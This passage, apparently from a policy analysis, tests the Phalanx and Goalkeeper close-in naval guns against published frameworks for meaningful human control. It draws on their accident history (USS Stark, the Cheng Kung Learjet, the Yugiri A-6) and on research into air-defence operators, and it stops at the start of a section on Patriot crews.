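The published criteria mostly measure the longer period, during which the weapon is active. Boulanin and colleagues recommend limiting this period, and Article 36 asks reviewers to consider how long the weapon might operate and how many times it might apply force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists both how long the weapon operates and how much time passes between a person's legal assessment and the weapon's use of force. If the person makes that assessment when switching on automatic mode, hours may also pass before the weapon uses force.

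Kwik offers two ways to measure a weapon's active time. One is the whole period in which the weapon operates independently, as with a sentry drone. The other is the time from deployment until the weapon applies force, as with a loitering munition, which circles in search of a target. For a ship's gun, both periods would start when the crew activates automatic mode, not when the radar finds a missile. A reviewer who passes the guns because an engagement takes seconds is therefore using neither measure.

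Cook's clock measures the time between the moment when people lose direct control, meaning the ability to abort or divert an attack, and the last moment when the weapon could hit something. If the operator's veto counts as direct control, people never lose control of Phalanx before it fires, and the gun gets an excellent score. But in a footnote to a sentence that names Phalanx, Cook treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if it works too fast for people to intervene in practice. On that view the clock would run for as long as automatic mode is on. Cook took this position from Human Rights Watch, where Docherty worked when she wrote the Campaign's more favorable verdict.

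His other examples include an air-to-air missile that flies for several minutes after launch and a planned unmanned vessel for hunting submarines that could go up to 90 days without human contact. A six-hour window falls between these and is comparable with the endurance of the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the Harpy as problematic, partly because civilians may enter the area during that time.

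The comparison with the Harpy is not entirely fair, because the Harpy searches a wide area for targets, while Phalanx waits for something to approach the ship. A long operating period is also easier to accept if other limits are tight. Boulanin and colleagues say that weapons which operate for long periods need narrower target profiles, tighter limits on area, fail-safe mechanisms and more control over the surroundings. A gun left in automatic mode all day in mid-ocean might meet that standard if it is set to fire only at fast-moving targets.

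### Place

The guns' short range helps them on any geographical test. Phalanx has an effective range of about 1,490 metres, so it covers roughly seven square kilometres at any moment. The air-to-air missile that Cook considers acceptable can hit targets up to about 100 km from its launch point.

But the gun moves with the ship. In a six-hour watch at 15 knots, a warship travels 90 nautical miles, and about 500 square kilometres of sea come within the gun's effective range. A commander who checked the surroundings when activating automatic mode would not have checked the area where the gun fires at the end of the watch. Article 36's questions about time and place are therefore hard to answer separately.

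On the open sea, civilians are usually few and visible on radar from far away. Cook scores open water more favorably than a city, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the high seas as a fully structured environment, meaning one without civilians or civilian objects. Boulanin and colleagues describe how users of air defense systems also warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out of an area while the weapon is active. They add that even with an exclusion zone, the user must still judge whether an attack is lawful.

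In a busy strait, the warship can still broadcast warnings, but merchant ships and airliners have their own routes to follow and little room to avoid it. Rounds that miss are also a danger, because the navy's solid rounds can travel 5,500 metres. In a harbor, docks, other ships and part of the town may be within that range. Neither place is the "restricted setting" that the guns' good grade depends on, and the crew can restore control only by using manual mode or switching the gun off.

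The ICRC's wording on civilian presence has become stricter. Its 2021 position, as the ICRC reprinted it, listed situations without civilians or civilian objects as an example of how states might limit use. The 2026 text requires that limit. Taken literally, the new wording would forbid automatic mode in any strait with merchant ships nearby, even if the ship expected a missile attack there. It would also be hard to reconcile with the land-based Phalanx, which may have towns around it.

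For land bases, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a "sufficiently structured" setting before allowing supervised automatic fire. The US Army's flight data, predicted impact points and self-destructing rounds help provide that structure. Whether they provide enough depends on the base, so a single grade cannot cover every land-based Phalanx.

### The user's information and power to intervene

How well informed the user is depends partly on who counts as the user. Kwik focuses on the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon. A ship's commander can know a great deal at that point, including the gun's limitations, its settings, the expected threat and the traffic nearby. If the gun seems unsuitable, the commander can leave automatic mode off, which Kwik considers the most powerful form of control. Judged this way, the guns score well, provided the commander keeps the information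 up to date.

The operator knows less about the object the gun is about to hit. The ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2025), describes this as a general feature of autonomous weapons, whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. This matters much more if the track could be a friendly aircraft than if it is a missile, because a commander who wants to stop every missile heading for the ship does not need to choose between them. A gun that receives information from the ship's other sensors should score higher here than one working alone. Boulanin and colleagues also note that an operator who sees a target only as an abstract symbol has less awareness than one with a view of it.

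The grade for intervention depends on how a framework words the requirement. Docherty credits Phalanx with an "opportunity" for a human override, which it clearly has. The ICRC asks for "timely" intervention, which is harder to satisfy. An operator watching closely may have about half a minute to spare against a single subsonic missile, but less than four seconds against one that appears very late. Only research on operators can show whether people can use even the longer margin.

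Two arguments favor the guns. First, operators can intervene before the gun chooses a target. If they see an airliner heading toward the ship, they can switch to manual mode minutes before it comes within range. Second, supervision may matter less against missiles than the checklists suggest. Boulanin and colleagues say that anti-materiel weapons might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if the weapon's settings and surroundings make it certain enough that no protected people or objects are at risk. A missile attack in empty ocean could be such a case.

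Neither argument justifies letting a gun fire automatically at boats and helicopters in crowded waters. The veto is most useful there because those targets are slow enough to give the crew minutes to act, but the crew could use the same minutes to decide whether to order the gun to fire.

Manual mode counts as stronger control if the operator has enough time and information to refuse to fire, so switching to it does not guarantee a better score. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, share Article 36's objection to operators who press a fire button on cue without understanding the situation. Boulanin and colleagues make the same point about weapons whose operators only approve the machine's choice, which they say could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

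### Accountability

Accountability is one of the criteria on which the guns score better, at least on paper. Officers approve the settings, a commander decides when to use automatic mode, and a crew member operates the console. This arrangement provides the command responsibility that Article 36 asks for. Article 36 also wants someone to answer for the technical performance of the weapon and its parts. Navies presumably have procedures for that, but outsiders cannot check them.

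Kwik ties accountability to what the deployer knew and caused. Because the guns follow simple rules, an officer who sets the minimum speed too low, or leaves automatic mode on near an airport, cannot easily claim that the result was unforeseeable. An officer using a weapon that nobody could predict might have a better excuse.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has acted reasonably. Before a gun hits a friendly aircraft, engineers have written the rules, officers have approved the settings, an operator has applied them to a sector, and the commander has activated the automatic mode, perhaps hours earlier. Boulanin and colleagues warn that spreading control among several people may dilute moral responsibility. The criteria can show that a chain of command exists, but finding out whether anyone in it has had to answer for a mistake requires accident inquiries.

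### Adding up limits or looking at each decision

Under most of these frameworks, strengths can compensate for weaknesses, which is largely why the guns pass. None of the frameworks uses this scoring, but if a reviewer gave two points for each pass in the table, one for each partial pass and none for a failure, the guns would score 12 out of 14 for a missile attack in open sea. They would still score 11 if the operator's veto turned out to be worthless, and only 13 if the operator had time to make an informed decision on every shot.

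On Sharkey's scale, a gun that needs approval for each attack is at level 3, one with a working veto is at level 4, and one with a useless veto is effectively at level 5, the lowest level of human control. The scale measures only who makes the decision, so it does not account for the empty sea, the narrow target profile or the missile's lack of a crew.

This makes the scale better at detecting weak supervision but worse at comparing risks. Phalanx in automatic mode is at level 4 both in mid-ocean and in a crowded strait, where a mistake would be far more likely to kill someone. The points system would clearly separate those two cases, but it would be much less likely to reveal that the person at the console had no practical influence.

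The next table shows what the main frameworks imply for a gun in automatic mode.

| Framework | Result | Who applied it to the guns |
|---|---|---|
| Docherty, for the Campaign | Seems to be within the bounds of meaningful human control | Docherty (Phalanx) |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Acceptable at level 4, if purely defensive and anti-materiel | Amoroso and Tamburrini (Phalanx) |
| Bode and Watts | Good limits on settings and surroundings, serious problems with supervision | Bode and Watts (air defense as a class) |
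| Article 36 | Pass against missiles; crewed targets call for tighter limits on time and place | Own application |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Strong on settings, variable on surroundings, weak on supervision at high speed | Own application |
| ICRC | Pass only where civilians are absent and intervention is timely | Own application |
| Kwik | Pass if the commander keeps information current and adjusts the limits | Own application |
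| Cook | Pass in open sea; doubtful in busy waters if the veto does not count | Own application |

Cook's test lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, but the result still depends heavily on the conditions of use. Cook puts interceptors that look for a particular signature in the middle of his scale for discernment, so whether the guns pass depends on their scores for time and geography. They score well on both in open sea with a working veto. If the veto is too slow to count and automatic mode is on for hours in a strait, they score poorly on both, and a middling discernment score cannot make up for that.

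Amoroso and Tamburrini try to combine the two approaches by starting from the scale, which would keep the guns out of automatic mode, and then allowing an exception because of what the guns shoot at. They argue in part that requiring a human decision on every incoming missile would create a serious security risk. This is a good argument for permitting automatic fire, but it concerns the danger of stronger control and does not show that the weaker control is adequate.

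Under the published criteria, human control at any level is adequate only if people can act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, someone is legally responsible, and a human rather than a machine makes the moral decisions that affect people. Against a missile in open water, the moral requirement is easy to meet because the gun is destroying an object with nobody in it. The chain of command provides for legal responsibility. It is doubtful that people can act as a fail-safe, because someone would have to notice an error and act within seconds.

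Bode and Watts regard the interaction between people and the machine as the decisive element of control, so meeting the other criteria would not make up for weakness there. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them, and they need to be able to question the machine's choice. A narrow target profile and an empty sea make a mistake less likely, but by this standard they do not give the operator control over a particular engagement.

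The disagreement is about when the human decision has to happen. The Campaign lists "sufficient time for deliberation" as a component of control but has not said whether it is mandatory. If a treaty required that time between detection and firing, Phalanx and Goalkeeper would not meet the requirement against the fastest missiles, where automatic mode is most needed. If the treaty let the crew deliberate before switching that mode on, the guns could meet it, as long as the crew switched the mode off when conditions changed.

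## What accidents and combat use show

An automatic gun is most dangerous, according to the published criteria, when something harmless can match its target profile and friendly ships or aircraft are close by. The known accidents with Phalanx largely fit this pattern, but the greatest loss of life connected with the gun came on a ship whose Phalanx never fired.

The table lists the eight best-known events, all involving Phalanx. The US Navy has published much of its investigation into the attack on USS Stark. For most of the other events, outsiders have to rely on news reports, later accounts and short official statements, which often leave out the gun's mode.

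| Date | Ship | What happened | Mode | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1983 | USS Antrim | Debris from a target drone hit the ship | Not public | 1 |
| 17 May 1987 | USS Stark | Two Iraqi missiles hit the ship, and the gun did not fire | Stand-by | 37 |
| 11 October 1989 | USS El Paso | Rounds hit USS Iwo Jima in an exercise | Not public, probably automatic | 1 |
| 25 February 1991 | USS Jarrett | The gun fired at decoy material and hit USS Missouri | Automatic | 0 |
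| 5 May 1994 | USS Lake Erie | The gun fired two rounds in port during maintenance | Circuit test | 0 |
| 17 September 1994 | Cheng Kung (Taiwan) | The gun shot down a Learjet towing a target | Automatic, though official accounts conflict | 4 |
| 4 June 1996 | Yugiri (Japan) | The gun shot down a US Navy A-6 towing a target | An officer gave the order to fire | 0 |
| 30 January 2024 | USS Gravely | The gun shot down a Houthi missile | Not public | 0 |

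### USS Stark and the gun on stand-by

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the US frigate Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq were at war, and the United States was not taking part. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at Stark, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian vessel. Stark fired nothing in its own defense, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

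Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the Department of the Navy (2018) has released his report with the opinions and many of the findings blacked out. Sharp found that Phalanx was on stand-by for the whole attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual mode. The sailor assigned to operate it had gone to the toilet about 19 minutes before the first missile hit, and he was still away when the missiles arrived. A senior technician had given him permission to leave, but neither of the officers running the watch knew.

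The crew had enough time to get the gun ready. Stark's radar picked up the Mirage at 8:58 p.m., 11 minutes before the first hit, and the officers on watch already knew about it from other American units. At 9:03 a sailor asked permission to send a radio warning. The tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's defense, told him to wait. Two minutes later the Mirage turned toward the ship, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. The Mirage launched its first missile at 9:07.

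The officers had assumed that the aircraft would fly past, as Iraqi aircraft usually did. Iraqi planes flew over American warships every day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, which analyzes separate inquiries by the Navy and Congress.

Those daily flights were also a reason to avoid automatic mode. Three days after the attack, the captain told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* also reports his claim that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp's finding contradicts that claim, but the reason for preferring manual mode was good and closely matches Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule that a person should approve every attack on a craft with people aboard.

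Manual mode, however, needs an operator at the console. Stark's crew avoided the risks of automatic fire but did not provide that supervision, and they failed to change the mode when the situation changed.

According to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the destroyer Coontz had handled a similar approach much better three days before the attack. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, loaded a missile and armed the decoy launchers. The aircraft never turned toward the ship. Stark's tactical action officer, according to the same analysis, should have switched Phalanx to automatic when the fighter turned toward Stark. The gun would have been in automatic mode for about four minutes before the first missile hit, with a known threat approaching. Even strict criteria for human control should allow that,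 provided no other aircraft were close.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles approached from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the area the gun could cover, and Stark never turned to give it a clear shot. The Naval Institute analysis concludes only that Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned.

The gun had also intermittently failed one of its routine tests, and technicians later traced the fault to a badly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. The captain knew about the failures but had not formally reported them, partly because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in an override setting. The crew had not fired it for eight weeks, and its calibration firing was overdue. Some crew members wrongly believed that practice firing was allowed only in an approved gunnery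 area.

Phalanx would have had to stop both missiles to prevent all the deaths. The Naval Institute analysis attributes the casualties to the second missile, which exploded. Sharp's report describes the first as more damaging, even though its warhead failed, because it carried burning fuel further into the ship. Heat or flames from the first missile appeared to have caused three of the deaths.

The Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and tactical action officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. A Navy review had recommended courts-martial. The Navy therefore held the two officers accountable to some extent, but for failing to use the weapons, which gives later captains a reason to switch such guns on early.

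The attack on the Stark is good evidence that leaving a gun switched off can lead to deaths. It is weaker evidence for automatic mode, because the crew never tried manual mode with an alert operator, which might have been enough against two subsonic missiles arriving 20 to 30 seconds apart.

### Friendly ships in the line of fire

On 11 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The gunfire hit the amphibious assault ship Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. Some later accounts date the accident to 13 October, but a newspaper story published that day, reprinted as *From a contemporary news report* (1989), dates it to Wednesday the 11th.

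The usual explanation is that the gun hit the drone, then fired on it again as it fell because the wreckage still registered as a threat, and Iwo Jima was in the line of fire. If so, the gun was probably in automatic mode, since it resumed firing at a drone that was no longer a threat.

The target profile failed because a falling drone can still be moving quickly toward the ship, so it may meet the gun's criteria for a target until it breaks up or disappears from the radar. An operator would have had little time to correct the mistake, because an object dropped from 300 feet, a common height for towed targets, reaches the water in a little over four seconds. In that time, the operator would have had to see that the drone was no longer a threat, notice that the gun was still treating it as a target, and stop the gun.

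The limits on where the gun operated also failed, and the crews could have dealt with that in advance. A rule keeping other ships out of the gun's possible lines of fire would have protected Iwo Jima even if the software had made the same mistake.

We can learn little about human control from an earlier accident that looks similar. In February 1983, the frigate Antrim's Phalanx destroyed a drone at close range off the US East Coast. Debris bounced off the sea into the ship and started a fire, and a civilian instructor aboard died. The gun had hit its intended target, but destroying something so close to a ship is dangerous whether a person or the gun decides to fire.

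The best-known case of a Phalanx firing at the wrong target in wartime came on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The battleship Missouri was shelling the coast of Kuwait, with the frigate Jarrett and other ships in support. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Some of its rounds hit Missouri, but nobody was hurt.

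Accounts differ on what set this off. Some connect it to a real attack shortly before five in the morning, when Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles toward the ships. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in the afternoon, during a false alarm. The crew of a British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. Jarrett's gun was already in automatic mode when the warning came. The afternoon version is more troubling because it means the activation window opened before the supposed attack, though it does not show how long before.

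The choice of mode was reasonable in either case, since Iraqi forces had fired missiles at the group that day. The target profile is harder to defend. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a sensible minimum speed should have excluded it. Public accounts do not explain why this failed to happen. The crew may have set the minimum very low, or the radar may have measured the cloud's movement wrongly.

The ships were reportedly two to three nautical miles apart, or about 3.7 to 5.6 km. That is well beyond the range at which Phalanx can reliably hit a missile, but mostly within the distance its rounds can travel. The area its rounds can reach is nearly 14 times as large as the area within its effective range. A commander who checks only within effective range will therefore overlook most of the area where the gun could hit friendly forces.

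Control over the engagement was also split between two crews. Missouri's crew decided to launch chaff, and Jarrett's decided to leave the gun in automatic. Both decisions made sense for their own ships, but together they caused the accident. Most of the published criteria concern what the commander of one weapon knows, and that commander may not know what another ship is about to launch.

Automatic mode did no harm during the morning attack that same day. Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanx guns from stand-by to automatic. One Silkworm fell into the sea, and the British destroyer Gloucester shot down the other with missiles. The War Zone reports that Missouri launched decoys that time too, but its Phalanxes never fired.

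The official explanation is thin. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* counts one Gulf War incident involving Phalanx, alongside others involving tanks and aircraft, and names low visibility as a major factor in all of them. Low visibility is a convincing explanation for tank crews in sandstorms at night, but not for a gun that finds its targets by radar. The Navy's own statement, issued more than six months after the fighting ended, mentioned "superficial damage" to Missouri.

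### Aircraft towing targets

In two accidents, Phalanx shot down the aircraft that was towing its target. In these exercises, a plane pulls a target past the ship on a long cable, and the gun is supposed to ignore the plane and hit the target. The gun's main tests do little to distinguish the two, because they move at the same speed and on the same course. While both are approaching, a profile that accepts one will also accept the other.

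The plane is safer once it has flown past the ship, because it is then moving away and no longer meets the requirement that a target be approaching. The exercise therefore depends on somebody holding fire until then.

On 17 September 1994, the Phalanx gun on the Taiwanese frigate Cheng Kung fired too soon as a civilian Learjet under contract to the military approached at 250 knots off Taiwan's southeast coast. The plane was still about 500 metres, or 3.9 seconds, from the safe zone. All four people aboard died.

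Investigators from Taiwan's defense ministry blamed a series of human errors. They thought the most serious was the captain's failure to post a lookout to confirm the plane's position by eye. Other safeguards were also missing because the ship was short of staff. The tactical action officer was supposed to track the plane but was busy passing messages, and the missile officer, who should have found the target on the gun's radar, was helping to navigate.

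The crew and the pilot had also become careless about what they said on the radio. Under the standard procedure, the pilot would report being overhead and clear the ship to fire, and the ship's controller would repeat the clearance. This time, the controller told the pilot to prepare for that point, and the pilot replied, "OK, ready". The weapons officer took this as permission and engaged the gun.

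The captain had ordered automatic mode, which skipped some of the safety steps, because he was worried about firing too late. The crew was not using the gun's remote panel in the combat information center, so the captain could not press its disengage button. The weapons officer had asked for reports on the target's track but not on the plane's, so he could not tell which of them the gun had locked on to. The officers were nominally supervising the gun, but they lacked the information and control they needed to do so.

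Changes to the exercise had made it more dangerous. The towing company normally used a cable of 13,000 to 15,000 feet but shortened it to 10,000 so that the plane could climb clear of nearby mountains. At 250 knots, the target would be about 24 seconds behind the plane instead of 31 to 36. On the same day, at the navy's request, the manufacturer's consultant increased the range at which the gun's radar detected targets. A change like that should be reviewed under Article 36 before the weapon is used again.

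The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, censured the military in 1995. It listed several of the same failures but criticized the crew for resorting to "manual control". That seems to conflict with the captain's reported order to use automatic mode, though the watchdog may have meant that the crew was working from the panel near the gun. Whichever mode the crew used, the gun fired after a person had wrongly concluded that it was safe.

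More people were held responsible for this accident than for most of the others. A court-martial gave the captain and two other officers probation, and the military punished the fleet commander. A Taipei court ordered the military to pay about 171 million Taiwan dollars to the insurer that had covered the loss of the plane.

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri repeated the mistake less than two years later. On 4 June 1996, in clear weather, its Phalanx shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder during a multinational exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. Both crew members ejected, and Yugiri's crew picked them up. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the exercise was meant to test how quickly the ship could respond. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet, then find and fire at the target behind it, but the gun locked on to the jet.

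Officials gave very different figures for the cable's length. Some put the target about 2.5 miles behind the plane, while a Japanese defense official told Reuters it was 100 metres behind. At the Taiwanese Learjet's speed, the crew would have had about half a minute between the plane and the target with the longer cable, but less than a second with the shorter one. With the shorter cable, the exercise would have been extremely dangerous even if the crew made no mistakes.

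The inquiry found that Yugiri's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left the area the gun could engage. It is unclear whether the order fired the gun directly or allowed it to fire by itself. Either way, a person made the decision shortly beforehand, and the gun still hit the wrong aircraft. Under many of the published criteria, such an order counts as stronger control than a veto. Here it did not prevent the accident, because the officer did not make sure that the plane was clear and that the gun was tracking the target.

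### Engagements that went as intended

On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. It came within a mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. If the missile was flying just below the speed of sound, it was five or six seconds from the ship at that distance. This was the first time a Phalanx had shot down a Houthi missile, and nobody reported damage or injuries.

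Engineers designed the gun for this situation. The case supports keeping a last layer of defense and should be weighed against the accidents. It is less useful for judging automatic mode, because public reports do not establish whether Phalanx fired by itself or on an operator's order. An operator who had followed the missile since it was far away could have given that order in time.

The land-based Phalanx has fired at real attacks much more often. By 2008, more than 20 were protecting American bases in the Middle East and nearby countries, and a spokesman for the manufacturer credited them with defeating 105 attacks, mostly by mortars. In August 2021, US forces used the system against rockets aimed at Kabul airport during the evacuation from Afghanistan. Limits on where the gun may fire are especially hard to rely on at an airport full of departing aircraft.

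The figure of 105 comes from a company that sells these guns. It leaves out the attacks that the guns failed to stop and does not show how often they fired at something that was not an attack. Even so, it suggests that the target profile works well against mortar shells, which follow predictable paths and look different from aircraft on radar.

Goalkeeper's public record is much shorter. The gun has destroyed drones and anti-ship missiles in trials, and the Dutch navy used it off Somalia to sink pirate boats it had already seized. Because people had chosen those boats and could take their time, the sinkings show that the gun can hit a small craft but don't show whether it can safely pick one out as a target.

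No public account appears to describe Goalkeeper hitting a friendly ship or aircraft, or shooting down a missile in combat. The lack of reported accidents might reflect a better design, since Goalkeeper reportedly has its own friend-or-foe check. But navies have installed far fewer Goalkeepers than Phalanxes, so Goalkeeper would be expected to have fewer accidents even if the two guns were equally likely to make mistakes.

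### Human error and machine error

Officials have mostly blamed people for these incidents. They did so for Cheng Kung and Yugiri, and the Navy punished two of Stark's officers. They also blamed people after the Phalanx on the cruiser Lake Erie fired two rounds in port at Pearl Harbor in 1994. Sailors were testing the firing circuit and did not know that live rounds were still in the ammunition feed, because nobody had properly done the required inspections. The rounds probably landed on an undeveloped mountainside. No software had selected a target, so this was a gun-handling accident.

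None of the published accounts of the wrongful firings clearly describes a broken part. El Paso's gun may have followed its rules exactly when it fired at the falling drone, and Cheng Kung's may have done the same when it fired at the Learjet. Jarrett's gun is the most likely to have malfunctioned, because chaff should have been too slow to trigger it. The only definite equipment fault is the loose wire on Stark, whose gun never tried to fire.

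Human error therefore only partly explains the two towing accidents. Both crews made serious mistakes, but these were dangerous because the gun could not distinguish the plane from the target. A better identity check might have saved both aircraft despite the crews' mistakes. It would not have protected Iwo Jima and Missouri, because the guns were not aiming at them. Those ships needed a rule against firing in their direction.

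The four cases in which Phalanx hit a friendly ship or aircraft look much alike when measured against the criteria for human control. In each, an object that nobody wanted to shoot matched the target profile, or a friendly craft was within range of the rounds, or both, and nobody stopped the gun in time. This supports the frameworks that set tighter limits where other craft are present, and gives little support to those that rely on the override to make up for loose limits.

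None of the four accidents happened to a ship alone in open water with a missile coming toward it. The guns score best on the criteria in that situation, and the known accidents give no reason to lower that score. There is also no widely known case of Phalanx shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft that its operators mistook for an attacker, as has happened with the Patriot and Aegis missile systems.

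### Why outsiders cannot calculate an error rate

The guns have made four wrongful hits in more than 40 years. Whether that is a very good record depends on how long they were in automatic mode, and navies do not publish that figure.

The simplest error rate would be the number of wrongful firings divided by the number of hours in automatic mode. Suppose a navy has used 100 guns for 30 years and had one wrongful firing. If each gun spent ten hours a year in automatic mode, the error rate would be one in 30,000 hours. If each spent 1,000 hours a year, it would be one in three million. A captain who planned to leave the gun in automatic for weeks would worry about the first rate but probably not the second.

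The designers of the Ship Self-Defense System set safety targets in hours between false firings, so the US Navy presumably has some way to check whether the system meets them. Phalanx's maintenance computer also reportedly stores data from every engagement. The missing figures may therefore exist, but outsiders cannot use them.

A useful error rate would have to count how often friendly aircraft and ships came within range while the gun was active, as well as total hours. An hour in automatic mode beside a busy air route is a much harder test than a month in an empty ocean, where the gun has almost no opportunity to hit a friendly aircraft or ship.

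Counting engagements instead of hours helps only a little. Suppose the land-based guns had fired at 105 attacks and harmed no civilians. By a standard statistical rule, if no failures occur in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 105 engagements, that is nearly 3% per engagement, a risk few people would accept around a town.

The count of accidents is also incomplete. A burst that hits a ship or an aircraft is hard to hide, especially if somebody dies, but one fired at a flock of birds or a patch of rough sea with nobody nearby may never appear outside a navy's own files.

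The crews of El Paso, Cheng Kung and Yugiri were all firing at practice targets. Live-fire exercises deliberately put friendly craft close to the gun's target, which makes accidents more likely than on an ordinary patrol. But the crews also know in advance what will approach, from where and roughly when, and nobody is trying to kill them. If they can still shoot the wrong aircraft under those conditions, a real attack could lead to worse mistakes.

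The record is also biased against the operators. If a Phalanx locked on to an airliner and the operator stopped it from firing, nobody would be hurt and there might be no public report. The list of accidents therefore can't show whether successful vetoes are common or very rare.

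## What research on operators shows

Phalanx and Goalkeeper pass many tests of human control partly because somebody at a console can stop them. This safeguard works only if that person notices that the gun has picked the wrong target, is confident enough to overrule it, and acts before it fires. Researchers have studied how well people do this mainly with larger missile systems and in experiments with volunteers. They have found good reason to doubt that people can reliably veto a wrong target within seconds, and have shown that people can also make serious mistakes when they have minutes.

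### Machine speed and human judgement

Bode and Watts examined the 28 air defense systems in their catalogue to find out whether decades of upgrades had left people with less say over individual decisions to fire. Eleven are close-in systems, including Phalanx and Goalkeeper. Another 11 defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles.

No public source directly measures how much operators can deliberate about each target, so researchers used two proxies. One is response time, meaning how quickly a system in automatic mode can go from detecting a target to engaging it. The other is the number of targets it can track and engage at once. A person can hardly deliberate about each target if the system acts within seconds or handles dozens together.

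They report a response time of around six seconds for five close-in systems, not including Phalanx: Goalkeeper, Crotale, Kashtan-M, Pantsir-S1 and Rapier. They doubt that anyone could think about a target and call off the attack in that time. Their doubt is reasonable, since Prengaman and colleagues allowed 15 seconds for a manual decision.

However, response time measures only how fast the machine can act, so it doesn't show how long the crew usually has. If Goalkeeper's radar picks up a subsonic missile 20 km away, the crew has about a minute before the gun opens fire at 1,500 metres. The number of targets a system can handle is also a rough guide for a gun. Phalanx can process six threats but fires at one at a time, whereas the Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 at once.

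Upgrades can help or hinder the operator. Goalkeeper's most recent upgrade reportedly lets it detect targets sooner and switch between them faster, partly because of new algorithms. Operators therefore get more warning but less time between targets.

Bode and Watts worked from press releases, government fact sheets, news reports and existing databases. They did not observe any crews, and they point out that the rules for using these weapons are mostly secret. A system may have an automatic mode that its users rarely switch on. Their catalogue is therefore good evidence of what the weapons can do without people, but their conclusions about operators depend on case studies of failures.

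### Five aircraft shot down by mistake

The case studies cover four missile systems, all of them larger than a ship's gun.

| Aircraft | Weapon | Deaths | Time to decide | What the operators lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on USS Vincennes | 290 | About 4 minutes | A correct reading of the aircraft's height |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | 2 | About 1 minute | A reason to doubt the system |
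| US Navy F-18, 2003 | Patriot | 1 | Not given | Awareness that the launchers would fire automatically |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | Not given | Data from other radars and civil air traffic control |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About 10 seconds | Contact with commanders and a full picture of air traffic |

The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had the most time to decide. On 3 July 1988 they were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. They mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired at it four minutes after it appeared on radar. They believed it was descending toward them, although their own display showed it climbing.

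A changed track number probably added to the confusion. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new number, and its old one now belonged to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. The nearby frigate Sides received the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker. Unlike the Sides, the Vincennes was already in a fight, and the Navy had given its commanders more freedom to fire after the attack on USS Stark the year before.

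The Iranian crew that shot down Flight 752 was also expecting an attack. Iran had struck bases housing American troops a few hours earlier, and commanders had warned of incoming cruise missiles. The operator tried to request permission to fire but could not get through. Bode and Watts think the weapon was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the system's rules should not have confused the two. If they are right, automatic rules might have protected the airliner better than the operator did. But they also cite an account that the Tor's automatic mode targets anything it does not recognize as friendly, in which case it would not have protected the airliner.

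In the Malaysian case, the launcher seems to have operated without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. Its crew may have known little except that something was flying overhead at 33,000 feet. Nobody has established how much of the engagement was automatic.

These cases are famous disasters, so they show how supervision can fail but not how often it does. The study has no comparable set of cases in which an operator caught a mistake in time. The disasters also were not all failures of automatic fire, since people ordered the shot on the Vincennes and probably in Tehran.

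Bode and Watts base their three conditions for meaningful control on these cases. Operators must understand the system, understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. To question it, they need time and a source of information other than the system itself.

Operators must also be able to call off the attack, but that ability is of little use if they have no grounds for using it. A console with a working stop control could therefore meet none of the three conditions.

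### Patriot crews and the problem of vigilance

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of real operators. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. After the system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army asked his laboratory to find out why.

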